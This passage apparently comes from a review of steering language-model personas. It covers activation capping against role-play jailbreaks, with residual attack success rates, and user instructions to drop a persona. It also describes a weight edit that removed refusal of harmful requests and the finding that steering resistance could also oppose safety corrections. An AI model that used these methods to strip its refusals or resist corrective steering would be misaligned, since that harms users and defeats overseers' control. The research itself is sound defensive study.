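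A short reminder of the assistant's identity, with an example answer in the expected style, restored its usual manner in nearly every model tested. Tests with control messages suggested that much of the effect came from the interruption itself, whatever the message contained. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that repeating the full persona prompt also reduces drift in long simulated conversations. Using a monitor to decide when to repeat it didn't improve overall stability. The study also notes that a stable persona may be consistently wrong, which applies to steered personas too.

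### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which personas set by a system prompt faded within a few turns because the model gave the prompt less and less attention. A steering vector doesn't fade, since the software adds it at every token. But a fixed vector shifts every reply by the same amount, so a conversation with a strong enough opposing influence can still move the model far from the Assistant persona.

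Activation capping sets a floor instead. If v has length 1, p is the projection of the activation h onto it, and τ is the floor, the capped activation is

h′ = h − min(p − τ, 0)v

Suppose the floor τ is 1 and the projection p is 0.4. Then p − τ is −0.6, and subtracting −0.6v from the activation raises the projection to 1. If p is 1.3, then p − τ is 0.3, the smaller of 0.3 and 0 is 0, and the activation doesn't change.

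An invented conversation shows the difference from a fixed vector. For simplicity, the example leaves out how a steered reply would affect the rest of the conversation.

| Reply | Projection without steering | With a fixed vector that adds 0.6 | With a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Tenth | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Twentieth | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Capping one layer did little, so Lu and colleagues capped several neighbouring layers, 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They tested the cap on attacks that give the model a role in which it is likely to comply with harmful requests. Without a cap, these attacks succeeded in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% according to the paper, or by "roughly 50%" according to Anthropic's summary of it. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge,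 school mathematics and emotional intelligence held up, and some rose slightly.

The remaining risk is large. A 60% cut from those success rates would leave 26% to 35% of the attacks working, whereas the same models gave harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked the questions without an attack. The researchers also seem to have chosen the layers and the floor using the same attacks on which they reported the result, so new attacks might succeed more often.

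The cap helped in some conversations that involved no attack. Qwen originally assured a user with worried relatives that they weren't losing touch with reality, but it answered more cautiously with the cap. Llama failed to recognise a mental health emergency until the cap was applied, when it recognised the signs of serious distress. These are individual examples, and the researchers replayed the user's original messages, although a real person might have reacted differently to the new answers.

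The cap may also alter many routine answers. Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of a large sample of answers, in which the models acted either as the Assistant or in one of the roles. They add that the average Assistant answer lies at about this level. If so, perhaps half of the Assistant's ordinary answers would fall below the floor and receive a small correction. The good ability scores suggest that these corrections do little harm.

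None of the three models was among the most capable available, and none had been trained to reason or used reasoning in the tests. The study reports capping results only for Qwen and Llama, and all its drift data come from simulated users. It also didn't compare the cap with a repeated reminder, which is cheaper and works through an ordinary text interface.

### Would a cap get in a specialist's way?

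Capping a model to keep it close to the Assistant persona probably wouldn't stop it from working as a specialist in a professional role. Lawyers, researchers and debuggers are near the Assistant end of the axis, and the uncapped models usually played these roles while still identifying as an AI. For example, they offered legal advice while saying that they were language models. A capped Qwen could still take on a role, but it redirected or refused harmful requests, as a developer would want a safe specialist to do.

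A cap is likely to weaken more colourful characters, because traits such as "dramatic", "enigmatic" and "subversive" point away from the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found features that move a model between the Assistant and role-play, and suggests that they partly overlap with whatever separates the Assistant from storytelling. A cap might therefore make a novelist's assistant or a game character blander.

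The angle between a persona vector and the Assistant Axis gives a rough estimate of how much of the persona would remain after the cap. Suppose the model starts exactly at the floor, and the developer pushes by 2 along a persona vector whose cosine with the axis is −0.3. The push moves the activation 0.6 down the axis and about 1.9 at right angles to it. The cap reverses the 0.6 but does not change the 1.9, so most of the persona remains. If the cosine is −0.9, the push moves the activation 1.8 down the axis and about 0.9 at right angles, so the cap removes most of the persona.

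Therapy-like conversations cause some of the strongest drift, so a counselling assistant needs protection from it more than most. But some of that drift may be the warmth and attention that a distressed person needs. The cap didn't lower scores on the emotional intelligence test, which is mildly encouraging, but that test can't show whether a patient would feel understood.

A developer could also replace the Assistant Axis with one built from the specialist's good answers instead of the Assistant's, and set the floor from those answers. The cap would then keep the model in the character the developer wants. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they test combining a persona vector with a cap.

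### Users who tell the model to drop the character

In tests by Wu, Yu and colleagues, vectors resisted attacks on the system prompt better than prompts did, but those tests didn't include fine-tuned models. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors, prompts and fine-tuning on 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, mathematical and loving ones, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

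Their training method starts with about ten first-person statements, such as a humorous assistant's claim that it enjoys playful banter. A larger model reads the statements and answers questions in that character, and the smaller model is trained to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then writes 10,000 reflections on its new character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on this text.

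Researchers tested the personas with 500 questions, adding one of eight instructions to abandon any role-play and answer naturally. A separate classifier then guessed which persona had written each answer. Prompted personas often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant. Steering held up much better than prompting on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen, and training was the most robust on average. This supports the claim that users find it harder to talk a model out of a steered persona than a prompted one. It also suggests that fine-tuning is more dependable for developers who can do it.

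The classifier measured only whether the persona was recognisable, so an exaggerated answer can score very well. One sarcastic answer from a steered model degenerated into long strings of capital letters. The researchers therefore used a judging model to pick the more coherent of two answers.

| Trained character compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
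| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The percentages show how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer. Better-chosen steering coefficients might have narrowed the gap, but Maiya and colleagues found them hard to set, and a developer would too.

Training a character into a model can also have side effects. Maiya and colleagues report little or no effect on general ability except with the deliberately harmful persona. Yet Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing. These drops are several times the margin of error and resemble the loss of accuracy in the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm. Maiya and colleagues also tested only three small models and used models as both classifier and judge.

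### Models that recover from steering

Models sometimes recover in the middle of an answer even though the steering continues, which McKenzie and colleagues call endogenous steering resistance. They asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. Llama 3.3 70B stopped, restarted and gave a better answer in 3.8% of about 4,900 trials. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, did so less than 1% of the time. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

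Reading irrelevant text in its own answer can be enough to make a model correct itself, which explains part of the result without assuming that the large model detects interference with its activations. The researchers took off-topic text from steered answers and gave it to an unsteered Llama as the beginning of its own answer. That model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in a matched comparison.

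The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The steered model's text scored 8.7 for relevance without any help, 30.4 when it continued from a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model corrected itself. Having relevant text to continue from therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some process inside the model that opposes the steering.

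At 3.8%, this resistance is a minor problem for a developer. It might be rarer still when the specialist persona suits the question, because a tax adviser's answer to a tax question doesn't look like a mistake. It could matter more when the user asks about something else and the vector keeps steering the answer back to tax. Users can also strengthen the resistance through prompting. Successful recoveries rose to 14.8% when Llama was prompted to stop and return to the subject if it noticed it was off topic.

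McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't distinguish helpful from hostile steering, so a model that gets better at resisting attackers may also get better at resisting a safety correction. They counted only recoveries made explicit in the model's output, so the true recovery rate could be higher. They didn't test personas or moods.

### Storing a vector in the weights

A developer who wants to distribute a steered model as an ordinary file, which needs no special software, can store a constant vector in it. The last operation in a layer multiplies a list of numbers z by a table of weights W, and it can also add a fixed list b, called a bias. Adding the steering vector to the bias gives

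Wz + (b + αu) = (Wz + b) + αu

The right-hand side is the layer's usual output plus α times the vector, as in steering. Sinii and colleagues trained their mathematical vectors in this form, with one set of bias terms per layer. The position of the bias matters because later operations in the same layer transform a bias placed before them, as Wu and colleagues show. A model whose layers have no final bias would need one added.

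Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, say that a constant vector can't go into the weights, but they mean the table W. Doubling z doubles Wz, whereas a constant vector stays the same whatever z is. They stored a different kind of steering, which multiplies the existing projection:

W′ = W + c·ddᵀW

Here d is the concept vector with length 1. If c is −1, the edit removes the concept. If c is 0.5, a projection of 0.4 onto d becomes 0.6, but a projection of 0 stays at 0, so the edit can't introduce an absent concept. The edit also has to cover all the layers. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) explains that changing one layer's weights affects only what that layer adds. Steering at the layer's output also affects everything carried over from earlier layers.

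Storing a steering vector in the model as a bias doesn't protect it from further training. Fine-tuning can change the bias directly. Even if the developer freezes the bias, training can change other weights until they cancel its effect.

### What later training does to a stored edit

Glass and colleagues stored two edits in five models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights. One removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the other shortened answers. They then gave the models ordinary further training, either fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning with a second model scoring the answers. The table gives averages over the five models.

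| Behaviour | Original model | After the edit | After fine-tuning on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of a brief answer, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Only about one in a thousand example answers was a refusal, yet fine-tuning on the examples undid 69% of the first edit's effect. The second edit survived better on average because the examples contained little that opposed short answers. Results varied widely between models, though. The three Llama models kept all of the second edit's effect, while SOLAR 10.7B lost it entirely. The two kinds of training used different data, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning generally undoes less of an edit's effect.

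Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, even in models that had gone back to refusing. To see how refusals can return while the edit stays in place, suppose a model refuses when x + y is above 1, where x is normally 2 and y is normally 0. The edit sets x to 0, so refusals stop. Training on a few refusals can restore them by raising y to 2 while x stays at 0. Glass and colleagues haven't identified what corresponds to y in real models.

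Checking a fine-tuned model only for the stored edit could therefore be badly misleading. In these experiments the training restored a safeguard, but it might equally cancel an edit that made a model more cautious. Glass and colleagues advise testing the behaviour again after any further training. Where the software allows it, they prefer to keep the vector outside the weights and recompute it. The same caution presumably applies to a trait suppressed by preventative steering, since later training data could encourage it again.

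The original models had also already learned to refuse, which may have made refusal easy to recover. A persona new to the model might behave differently. Glass and colleagues tested no personas, moods or fields of expertise, and Maiya and colleagues didn't report whether their trained characters survive further fine-tuning.

### Moving to a new version

A vector kept outside the weights may still work after the model changes, depending on how closely the old and new models are related. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), a persona vector trained on Llama 2 7B also steered two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2. One was fine-tuned on Chinese examples, and the English-derived vector worked even when the questions were in Chinese. Sinii and colleagues swapped vectors for mathematical reasoning between base, chat and specialist mathematical versions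 of the same model, and in most cases some of the improvement carried over.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues followed vectors over a much longer stretch of training in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 saved stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight model whose developers publish its earlier versions. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. These early vectors still steered the finished chat model, though later ones generally worked better. The results were broadly similar for Apertus 8B, a multilingual model, except that evil vectors extracted during most of its pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

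The earliest OLMo vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so steering with an early vector mostly pushes the model in directions other than the final vector's. After a model update, a vector may therefore still produce its trait but have different side effects, which a developer who checks only the trait would miss.

Shorter training moves directions much less. In *Capsule Lens* (2026), concept directions at one layer still had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to 0.98 with the originals after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. These directions were for ordinary words, such as "breakfast" and "police", but the result suggests that a steering vector might remain usable after a minor update.

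When a new model is trained from scratch, its activations may have a different number of entries from the old model's, in which case the old vector can't be added to them. Even if the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the numbers to mean the same thing. The developer has to extract the vector again, and the Assistant Axis gives some hope that the new model will have one. Lu and colleagues compared the direction along which roles differ most across their three unrelated models and found that the order of the roles along it was very similar, with correlations above 0.92.

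An equivalent vector may not work equally well in a new version of a model, as the different scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B on the 512-concept benchmark suggest. No published test appears to follow a persona, mood or expert vector through successive releases of a commercial model and check both its effect and its side effects each time. Until one does, a company would be wise to treat every new version as an unsteered model. Extracting the vectors again would be quick, but the company would also have to reset every coefficient and floor and repeat its safety tests.
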